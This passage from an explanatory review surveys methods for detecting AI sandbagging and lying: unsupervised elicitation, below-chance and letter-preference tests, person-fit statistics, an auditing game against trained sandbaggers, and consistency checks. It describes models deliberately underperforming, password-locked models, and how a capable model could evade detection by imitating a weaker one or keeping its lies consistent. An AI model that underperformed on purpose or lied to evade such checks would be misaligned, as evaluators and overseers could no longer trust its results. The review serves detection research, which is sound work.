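A batch can also provide a check when there is only one model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let the other questions in the batch take the place of a peer. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label thousands of statements as true or false without any answer key. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score on two counts:

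- **Mutual predictability.** For each statement, the model calculates the probability of its label after reading the other statements with their labels. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities.
- **Consistency.** The method subtracts a penalty for each contradiction, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

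The first term alone would bring back the problem of unanimous answers. When the researchers removed the consistency check from a task that compares two replies to a user, the method almost always gave everything the same label. This seldom happened on a set of common misconceptions. There is less danger of the model swapping every true and false than there is in peer prediction, because the model already has some idea of what "true" and "false" mean. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

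The method did almost as well as training on correct labels:

| Task | Trained on correct or human labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender from a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

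People got only about 60 percent right on the last task, so the method can bring out abilities that human labels would miss. It also worked at a larger scale, when Wen and colleagues used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant matched a version trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had made a stronger claim about a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their announcement of the method. They reported that its unsupervised version outperformed the one trained with human supervision.

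The method finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

### How much of the gain comes from mutual predictability?

Much simpler methods achieve most of the same improvement. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, showed models a few examples with random labels before asking them to label new ones. This closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels cannot teach a model which answers are right, so the examples must help mainly by making the task clear. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

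Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results, although they used the published code and confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to 46 percent before the model had labelled all 256 examples, and an evaluator without an answer key would not have known when to stop.

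They also found a problem in the test on common misconceptions. Its consistency rule required answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their *correct* labels were the same, so if the model recognised one answer as false, the rule could reveal that others were false too. When the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods improved less or collapsed. They did not test Wen and colleagues' method at that size.

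*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that mutual predictability, debate between models and training on one's own predictions all have roughly the same goal of making a model's answers across many questions as probable as possible when taken together. This improves accuracy if the model's initial probabilities approximate the process that generated the data well. If a model had learned to answer wrongly in a consistent way, its wrong answers could be highly coherent too.

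Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than the truth stands out. When they added a remark to maths problems that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Such a feature causes the same problem as a shared cue, even if no reporter chooses to exploit it.

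The methods also struggled to separate safe from malicious computer commands when at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe. They were overconfident on questions with no objective answer, giving political opinions scores about as extreme as those for maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less computation, and found none that was reliable across these challenges. They did not test models that deliberately interfere with the process.

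## Can a model's pattern of right and wrong answers reveal deliberate underperformance?

A model's pattern of right and wrong answers can reveal deliberate underperformance if the pattern is strange enough. A test-taker who scores far below blind guessing must know many of the right answers to avoid them. One who misses easy questions while getting hard ones right does not look like an honest test-taker of any ability. But a capable model shows neither sign if it answers the way a weaker model would.

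In capability tests, the evaluator usually has an answer key, so it can tell which answers are wrong but not whether the model got them wrong on purpose. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because a low score suggests that a model is safe to release. Here the evaluator aims to detect deliberate underperformance rather than deter it.

Van der Weij and colleagues measured sandbagging, previously a theoretical worry, in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). According to Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, they showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their general performance, and that people could steer a model's test scores. They used both instructions and further training. One of their methods, *password-locking*, makes a model underperform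 unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, so such models are useful for testing detection methods. Van der Weij and colleagues also proposed examining how a model's accuracy changes with question difficulty.

In these experiments, people made the models sandbag. Cacioli also cites work by Meinke and colleagues from the same year, in which some leading models schemed on their own, including by strategically underperforming.

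### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists have long dealt with people who feign an impairment, for example to avoid punishment. One of their tools is the forced-choice test, in which people choose between two answers to each question and guess if they do not know. Someone with a genuine impairment gets about half of the answers right by guessing, so someone who scores well below half must be recognising right answers and avoiding them.

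*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who answered "I do not know" to nearly everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji, who was examining him for the court, laid out two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The probability of guessing wrong ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Another suspect got only 5 out of 22 right, and a guesser would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time.

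Forced-choice tests rarely flag an honest person as a feigner, but they miss many feigners. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) summarises laboratory studies in which below-chance scores identified 40 to 60 percent of feigners, and the tests correctly classified about 95 percent of genuine cases. About 40 percent of participants said they had picked wrong answers on purpose, while 45 to 50 percent had guessed how the test worked and given a mixture of right and wrong answers.

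The same arithmetic applies to multiple-choice tests of language models. With more options, a guesser is wrong more often, so each wrong answer is weaker evidence of deliberate underperformance. With four options, a guesser has a 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056 probability of getting all 10 questions wrong, just above the customary 5 percent threshold. The probability of getting every question wrong by guessing falls below that threshold after 5 questions with two options, 11 with four and 29 with ten.

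With more questions, a score much closer to chance can reveal deliberate underperformance. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions would average 25 right, and the probability of it getting 16 or fewer is about 0.02. With 1,000 questions, the probability of it getting 22 percent or less is even lower.

A model that does not know the answers may favour one letter instead of guessing evenly. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, give a formula that allows for this. If a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its expected score is

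p(A) × q(A) + p(B) × q(B) + p(C) × q(C) + p(D) × q(D)

Here p(A) is the share of questions whose correct answer is A, and q(A) is the share of questions to which the model answers A. The sum is a weighted average of the four shares in the answer key, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the researchers' test, the rarest correct letter was D, at 23.7 percent. Answering blindly would therefore score at least 23.7 percent on average, and a score far below this means the model used its knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them.

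Gan and colleagues asked two leading models to answer 250 questions at a given percentage of their ability. They scored as follows:

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80 percent | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60 percent | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40 percent | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30 percent | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 percent | 1.2% | not tested |

A score of 1.2 percent is 3 right answers out of 250, while blind answering would produce at least 59 on average. Both models could therefore identify the right answers they were avoiding. They were so easy to catch because they were bad at hitting the requested level. They would have passed this test if they had kept their scores above what blind answering produces. For example, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.8 to 32.0 percent when the researchers told it to answer as a beginner would, and it spread its answers over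 all four letters.

### Small models that settled on a letter

Small models often respond differently to such requests. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to deliberately underperform on ten-option questions, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10 percent expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

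Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly did not follow the instruction. They gave the same answer as before to between 61 and 89 percent of the questions in each subject. The third, Llama-3-8B, got worse, but by favouring options in the middle of the list. It chose E 32 percent of the time and F 26 percent, regardless of which answer was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher with the instruction than without it.

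Some small models can avoid right answers if the instruction is specific enough. When Cacioli asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4 percent in one subject and Phi's as low as 3.0 percent. Neither model seems to have interpreted the less specific instruction, "deliberately underperform," as a request to find the right answer and avoid it. Llama's score stayed above chance in every subject, even with the specific instruction.

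The clustering on E might have come from the order of the test's options. To check, Cacioli rotated the options in a follow-up study so that every answer appeared under a new letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1 percent of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4.3 percent when it was A, compared with 38.0 percent overall when it answered honestly. But on individual questions, it picked the same letter before and after the rotation only 37.3 percent of the time. The preference for certain letters is therefore much clearer across the batch than in any single answer.

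An evaluator can measure this preference with *entropy*, scaled so that it is 1 when a model uses every letter equally often and 0 when it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. The calculation doesn't require an answer key but, like a quota, it cannot detect a model that gets everything wrong while using every letter equally often.

The wording of the instruction makes a large difference. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, compared six instructions on two Llama models:

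- A vague instruction lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points but left the entropy above 0.9, so an entropy test would have missed it.
- An instruction to underperform made the models choose one letter for 50 to 64 percent of questions, but they still did better on easy questions than on hard ones.
- An instruction to work out the likeliest answer and then choose a different one made the models answer I to 99.9 and 87.4 percent of questions. They also chose I when the prompt specified an answer format but contained no question.

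A test based on letter preference and one based on sensitivity to difficulty gave the same result for only three of the six instructions, so the two signals are partly separate.

Cacioli warns that nobody knows how often an entropy test would flag a model that is not sandbagging, and that more capable models may not rely on favourite letters. Claude's and Gemini's scores of 1.2 percent support the second warning, since a model that always chose one letter could not have scored so low.

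### Missing easy questions and answering hard ones

Feigners can also reveal themselves by how their accuracy changes with difficulty. Most people gradually do worse as questions get harder. Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster in which feigners did worse than chance on easy questions and moved towards chance as the questions got harder.

People who feign an impairment often misjudge what makes a task harder for someone who has it. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 people to pretend to be red-green colour-blind and repeatedly pick the green square from a pair. All tried to look as though they were guessing. For about half of them, the researchers made the colours fainter on some trials. Fainter colours make the task look harder, but make no difference to someone who cannot tell the colours apart. In that group, 28 percent gave answers that were significantly related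 to how faint the colours were, compared with 5 percent of simulated genuine cases.

*Item response theory* turns the relationship between ability and difficulty into a statistical model. It places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In the widely used two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The evaluator estimates all these numbers from the answers of many test-takers.

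This approach also works for language models. Luo, Wu and colleagues applied it to 71 language models answering medical questions (*Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, 2025). They estimated the questions' properties from the answers of most of the models, then estimated the remaining models' abilities from some of their answers. With these estimates, they correctly predicted 83.3 percent of the remaining models' results on the other questions.

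A *person-fit statistic* measures how improbable a pattern of right and wrong answers is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes in a form equivalent to

l_z = Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ / √(Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)wᵢ²), where wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))

Xᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and Pᵢ is the probability that the test-taker would get it right. The weight wᵢ is positive for questions the test-taker will probably get right and negative for ones it will probably get wrong, so l_z falls when the test-taker misses an easy question or gets a hard one right. The denominator is the standard deviation of the numerator, so an l_z of −2 is two standard deviations below what the evaluator would expect from an honest test-taker.

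Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each of 10 easy questions right and a 0.3 chance of getting each of 10 hard ones right. The weights are ln 9 = 2.20 for the easy questions and ln(3/7) = −0.85 for the hard ones. If the model gets 9 easy and 3 hard questions right, as expected, l_z is 0.

Now suppose it gets 6 of each right. The overall score is still 12, but the numerator is (−3 × 2.20) + (3 × −0.85) = −9.13, and dividing by the standard deviation of 2.42 gives −3.8. Any particular set of answers with 6 and 6 right is about 9,300 times less probable than one with 9 and 3 right.

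A model that holds back evenly avoids this problem. If it gets 7 easy questions and 1 hard one right, the evaluator will estimate a lower ability. With a discrimination of 1 for every question, the probabilities at that ability are 0.7 and 0.1, so the pattern is again exactly what the evaluator expects. The three cases compare as follows:

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Total | l_z | Estimated ability |
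|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 | unchanged |
| Holding back on easy questions | 6 | 6 | 12 | −3.8 | unchanged |
| Holding back evenly | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1.35 lower |

The last column suggests a second test. An *ability-shift test* compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate.

The evaluator must also choose a threshold below which l_z is suspicious. If the evaluator knew an honest test-taker's true ability, l_z on a long test would approximately follow the standard normal distribution, and about 5 percent of values would be below −1.64. But the evaluator has to estimate ability from the same answers, which pulls the expected pattern towards the observed one. In the extreme case where all the questions have the same difficulty and discrimination, l_z is always zero if the evaluator uses the ability that best fits the answers. Sinharay explains that the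 usual thresholds therefore flag too few people, even on long tests, and derives a simpler version of a correction that Snijders proposed in 2001. An evaluator can also set the threshold from the results of ordinary test-takers.

### Testing person-fit on language models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 questions in total. They then tested whether person-fit could catch models they had told to sandbag.

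For this test, the researchers used 196 requests for harmful help from HarmBench. A refusal counts as the right answer, so a hard question is a request that few models refuse. The researchers told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Sandbagging therefore raised the score, because the models were faking good behaviour instead of incompetence.

The researchers worded the instruction plainly, as a persona, or with an incentive. They applied it to every question, only to the type of harm the model was worst at refusing, or only to questions with a trigger phrase. The evaluator didn't need honest answers from the suspect model for comparison. It flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less, and 10 percent of 171 ordinary models also scored that low. A standard normal distribution would have put the 10 percent threshold at −1.28, making the test less sensitive.

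| Questions on which the model was extra cautious | Runs that person-fit flagged | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) | about +0.3 |
| Those with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) | about +0.3 |
| All of them | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 |

A selectively cautious model refuses some requests that few models refuse but complies with others that most models refuse. A model that is extra cautious throughout mostly looks like an ordinary strict model. The incentive wording was an exception, with person-fit flagging 7 of 10 uniformly cautious runs, compared with only 4 of 21 under the other two wordings.

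The ability-shift test filled most of this gap by estimating each model's ability from 40 questions and flagging any change large enough for a test of that length to detect. It caught 84 percent of the uniform runs, including every plain or persona run that person-fit had missed. Together, the two tests caught 94 to 97 percent of runs, whichever questions the instruction covered.

The second test needs an earlier record of honest performance, because a model that has sandbagged since its first evaluation will show no change. An ability can also change for reasons other than sandbagging, such as an update to the model. In a related check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one online model's results on a truthfulness test had changed on 33.6 percent of questions in two months, when ordinary variation would account for only 2.0 percent.

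*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a test that uses a series of scores to judge whether an AI agent's low scores fit sandbagging or incompetence better. In its theoretical model, the agent is evaluated repeatedly until a fixed end point, or until its danger level passes a safety threshold. Cacioli notes that nobody had tried the test on real models.

A false-positive rate of 10 percent also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a flag. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models sandbag selectively, and person-fit catches 9 of them. It will also flag about 99 of the 990 honest models, so only one in twelve flagged models is a sandbagger. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice about how many honest models to re-examine. An evaluator who re-examines every model that fails either test will get at least as many false alarms as with person-fit alone.

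Some of those false alarms may come from models whose accuracy does not depend on how hard the questions are. Luo and colleagues found models of this type among ordinary models, along with a second type whose accuracy did depend on difficulty. A model of the first type can miss easy questions and answer hard ones without trying to hide anything.

The experiment also had only 10 or 11 runs for each combination of wording and scope, and all the models were following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models with further training might be harder to catch, and that they have not shown their methods would detect a model trained to evade them. The experiment also does not show whether a model that pretended not to know things would produce equally strange patterns.

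### Auditors against trained sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators ran as a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform under certain conditions. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The other three models were honest, although two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

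The blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It could compare them with a small model it knew to be honest, but not with one another. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, flagging Oak as a sandbagger. It also suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model but no longer flagged Oak, so it got two out of five right.

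The main techniques performed as follows:

| Technique | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading answers for suspicious mistakes | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but raised doubts about honest models |
| Changing the prompt to improve performance | Helped some honest models more than Cedar |
| Looking for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Picked out Cedar, but also reacted to double negatives |
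| Training the model on one correct example of the task | Restored the performance of both sandbagging models, but sometimes improved honest ones too |

One of the honest models was a copy of the small comparison model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size, so it put the probability that the model was sandbagging at 95 percent.

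The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, where it caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Those models had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and some of their mistakes looked deliberate. In the main game, the red team instead trained its sandbagging models to imitate a real weaker model. Cedar's wrong answers then closely resembled the weaker model's honest mistakes, even on tasks Cedar had not been trained on.

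A model's answers don't show how well it could have answered, so a strong model can avoid detection by imitating a weaker one. If it gives every possible set of answers with the same probability as the weaker model, any statistic calculated from the answers will behave the same way for both, however many questions the evaluator asks. This applies to below-chance scores, letter frequencies, contradictions between related answers and person-fit statistics such as l_z, which were not among the blue team's techniques. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator needs another source of information, such as an honest earlier record, the model's internal activity or the effect of further training.

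Real imitations may be less than perfect. Gan and colleagues adjusted a model with 4 billion parameters until it scored about as well on four-option questions as one with 1.7 billion. They then compared accuracy by difficulty:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, unaltered | 98% | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| Larger model, adjusted to match the smaller one | 78% | 80% | 41% | 75% |
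| Smaller model | 83% | 87% | 15% | 73% |

The last column includes questions without a reliable difficulty rating. The adjusted model still answered many hard questions that the smaller one could not, and it missed more of the easy ones. It also chose D for 46 percent of its answers, while the smaller model chose no letter more than 28 percent of the time. An evaluator with the right comparison model could have noticed both differences. The difference on easy and hard questions may be somewhat exaggerated, because the smaller model was one of the six whose answers determined the difficulty ratings.

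The imitation was much closer on tasks that required a model to call a software tool in a fixed format. On these tasks, the adjusted model's accuracy varied with difficulty much as the smaller model's did, and it made similar kinds of errors. Gan and colleagues found this in only one family of models, and an attempt to repeat it in another was inconclusive.

Models that are only instructed to seem weaker tend to be less convincing than models trained to do so. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models played school students of different abilities so that researchers could estimate how hard maths questions were. Models that were weaker at maths often simulated struggling students better than highly proficient models, which had trouble making realistic mistakes. A detection method that works on prompted models may therefore fail on models trained to imitate a weaker one.

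Further training was the most effective technique in the auditing game, and it works even if the model's mistakes don't look unusual. The blue team trained most of the models, each time on a single correct solution, and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's gains were large on every kind of task tested and roughly matched the extent of its underperformance. The team ran out of time to try this on the padded copy or on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

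However, a rise in the score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. One of the honest models gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and so did the small comparison model on a set of reasoning tasks. The size of the rise also does not show how much ability a model was hiding. The password that unlocked Oak's full performance raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training was probably new ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly to remove possible sandbagging before measuring what a model can do. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

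## Do logically related questions expose lies that isolated questions miss?

Logically related questions can expose lies that would go unnoticed in isolated answers, but only if the liar's answers contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning an election and a 50 percent chance of not winning. The evaluator can tell before the vote that at least one of these figures is wrong. This *consistency check* requires neither an answer key nor the difficulty ratings used in a person-fit statistic, but it does not show which answer is wrong or whether the error was deliberate.

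### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency checks for AI systems whose answers people cannot judge directly. The evaluator asks questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, whatever those answers are. If the system's answers break the relation, at least one is false.

The first tests used chess, where programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change who should win. Yet Leela's rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put Black's chances at zero once the move was played.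 Eight times as much computation reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast future events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Relation | What the forecasts must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
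| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A sprint record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations that the researchers examined. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell to 2.9 percent, but the other two kinds of violation they retested did not decrease.

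In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 used a suspect's criminal record to decide whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. Nobody had asked any of these systems to deceive, and Leela cannot, so contradictions alone are poor evidence of lying.

### Consistency and accuracy in AI forecasters

To compare violations of different relations, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treated forecasts as prices and calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against them. If the forecasts for an event and its opposite are p and q, the guaranteed profit is

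−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks.

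The researchers then found that whether consistent forecasters were also more accurate depended on the check. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. On two sets of questions, violations involving conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score, while violations involving negation had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster who says 50 percent to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

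In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer link across 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a share's return on the next trading day. They measured incoherence as the smallest amount each forecast must be allowed to move for the whole set to become consistent. For example, one model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 instead of 0.7833 to the combined range. Moving each of the three figures by about 0.011 closes the gap.

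No model was fully coherent. Averages ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (correlation 0.91), although they differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was more favourable, reporting that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. The way an evaluator asks the questions can matter a great deal. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.

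Models can become more consistent as a by-product of learning to forecast. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on the outcomes of events reduced violations, even though the training did not target them. But it is also possible to remove contradictions without adding much truth. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways to repair the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news:

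| Repair | Change in violations | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical adjustment to a consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Language model without special training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Language model trained to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

The second repair produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. A deceptive system that could see all the related questions could make its answers consistent in the same way before giving them.

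### Sixty chances to slip

Suppose a careless liar has a 5 percent chance of contradicting itself on each set of related questions. One set will probably reveal nothing. But if the sets are independent, the liar has about a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through 60 of them without a contradiction, so the evaluator has about a 95.4 percent chance of catching it.

Independence matters more here than the number of sets. Suppose the 60 sets cover 12 topics, with five sets on each, and the liar either keeps its story straight throughout a topic or slips on all five sets. The evaluator then has only 12 real chances to catch it. Or suppose that half of all liars slip on 10 percent of sets and the other half never slip. The average is still 5 percent, but extra questions cannot catch the careful half:

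| How the sets are related | Caught with 60 sets | Caught with 600 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Same 12 topics, with all sets on a topic passing or failing together | 46% | 46% |
| Half of liars slip on 10 percent of sets, half never slip | 50% | 50% |
| All sets pass or fail together | 5% | 5% |

Repeating the same questions cannot replace asking new ones. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions in five rounds, it answered 95 percent of them identically every time.

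The calculation also leaves out honest reporters, who contradict themselves too. An honest model that contradicts itself on 1 percent of sets has a 45 percent chance of doing so at least once in 60 sets. An evaluator who treated a single contradiction as proof of lying would accuse almost half of such models.

The evaluator can do better by comparing the number of contradictions with the number expected from an honest model. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 5 percent of independent question sets when it is honest and 10 percent when it lies. If the evaluator flags any model with seven or more contradictions in 60 sets, it catches 39 percent of liars and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest models. With 240 sets and a threshold of 19, it catches about 88 percent of liars with a similar rate of false alarms.

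A suitable baseline is hard to find. In Andrews and Sarkar's results, coherence varies by a factor of about 100 among honest models, so one model is a poor guide to another. An earlier run of the same model helps only if the evaluator has good reason to think that run was honest. The conditions must also match, because added details in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. A remark that the requester's "gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the additions that raised it most. An increase over the baseline may therefore come from a distraction, harder questions or a different prompt rather than dishonesty.

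### Lies that stay consistent

Suppose a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, but a model tries to convince the evaluator that the limit is 20. The evaluator asks whether the bridge can carry 10, 30 and 50 tonnes. The true answers are yes, yes and no. If the model lies carelessly, it might answer no, yes and no, which is impossible because a bridge that can carry 30 tonnes can also carry 10. But if it answers every question as if the limit were 20, it will say yes, no and no, which is as consistent as the truth.

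More related questions will not help, because each has an answer that fits a bridge with a limit of 20 tonnes. A consistency check can show only that the answers could all be true together. The same holds for probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar base their measure on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of forecasts allows no guaranteed profit exactly when it fits *some* probability distribution. That distribution can be absurd, as in their example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150 percent.

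To catch a careful liar, the evaluator must connect its story to something already known. Suppose the liar says a bridge can't carry 30 tonnes, but the evaluator knows that a 30-tonne lorry crossed it safely last week. When asked about the lorry, the liar must either deny a known fact or contradict its earlier answer. Related questions force the liar to tell more lies to stay consistent, and the more it tells, the more likely one is to conflict with a fact the evaluator can check, so a single known answer can help test many others.

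Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect dishonest answers, assuming that consistency is easier for someone who tells the truth. Asking the questions in separate conversations should make it even harder for a liar to stay consistent. If one copy of the model falsely gives the limit as 20 tonnes and another gives it as 25, a few questions about loads in between may expose the lie. But shared instructions or training could lead every copy to give the same false figure. Separate conversations also make honest models less consistent, so the evaluator has to tolerate more contradictions before becoming suspicious.

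Feigned ignorance is easier to maintain than a false story, because "I don't know" contradicts very little. Logically related questions don't expose a strong model that closely imitates a weaker one, because it contradicts itself in the same ways the weaker model does.

### Asking unrelated questions after a suspected lie

A consistent lie contains no contradictions, but a model may still behave differently after telling it. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues tested this in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) with 48 fixed yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying in general, some were simple factual questions, and some had no right answer, such as a request to choose at random between yes and no.

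The researchers asked each question immediately after the suspected lie, then reset the conversation before asking the next, so one answer could not influence another. A simple statistical classifier used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied. The researchers trained it on 1,792 statements by GPT-3.5, about half of them lies they had told GPT-3.5 to produce. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model normally got the question right.

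They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Without any retraining, the detector performed as follows:

| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 with further training to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
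| Two smaller models, following instructions to lie | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, lying to achieve a goal such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5, agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The last figure rose to 0.74 when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to yes and no instead of only its chosen answer. Even questions in an invented language helped. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

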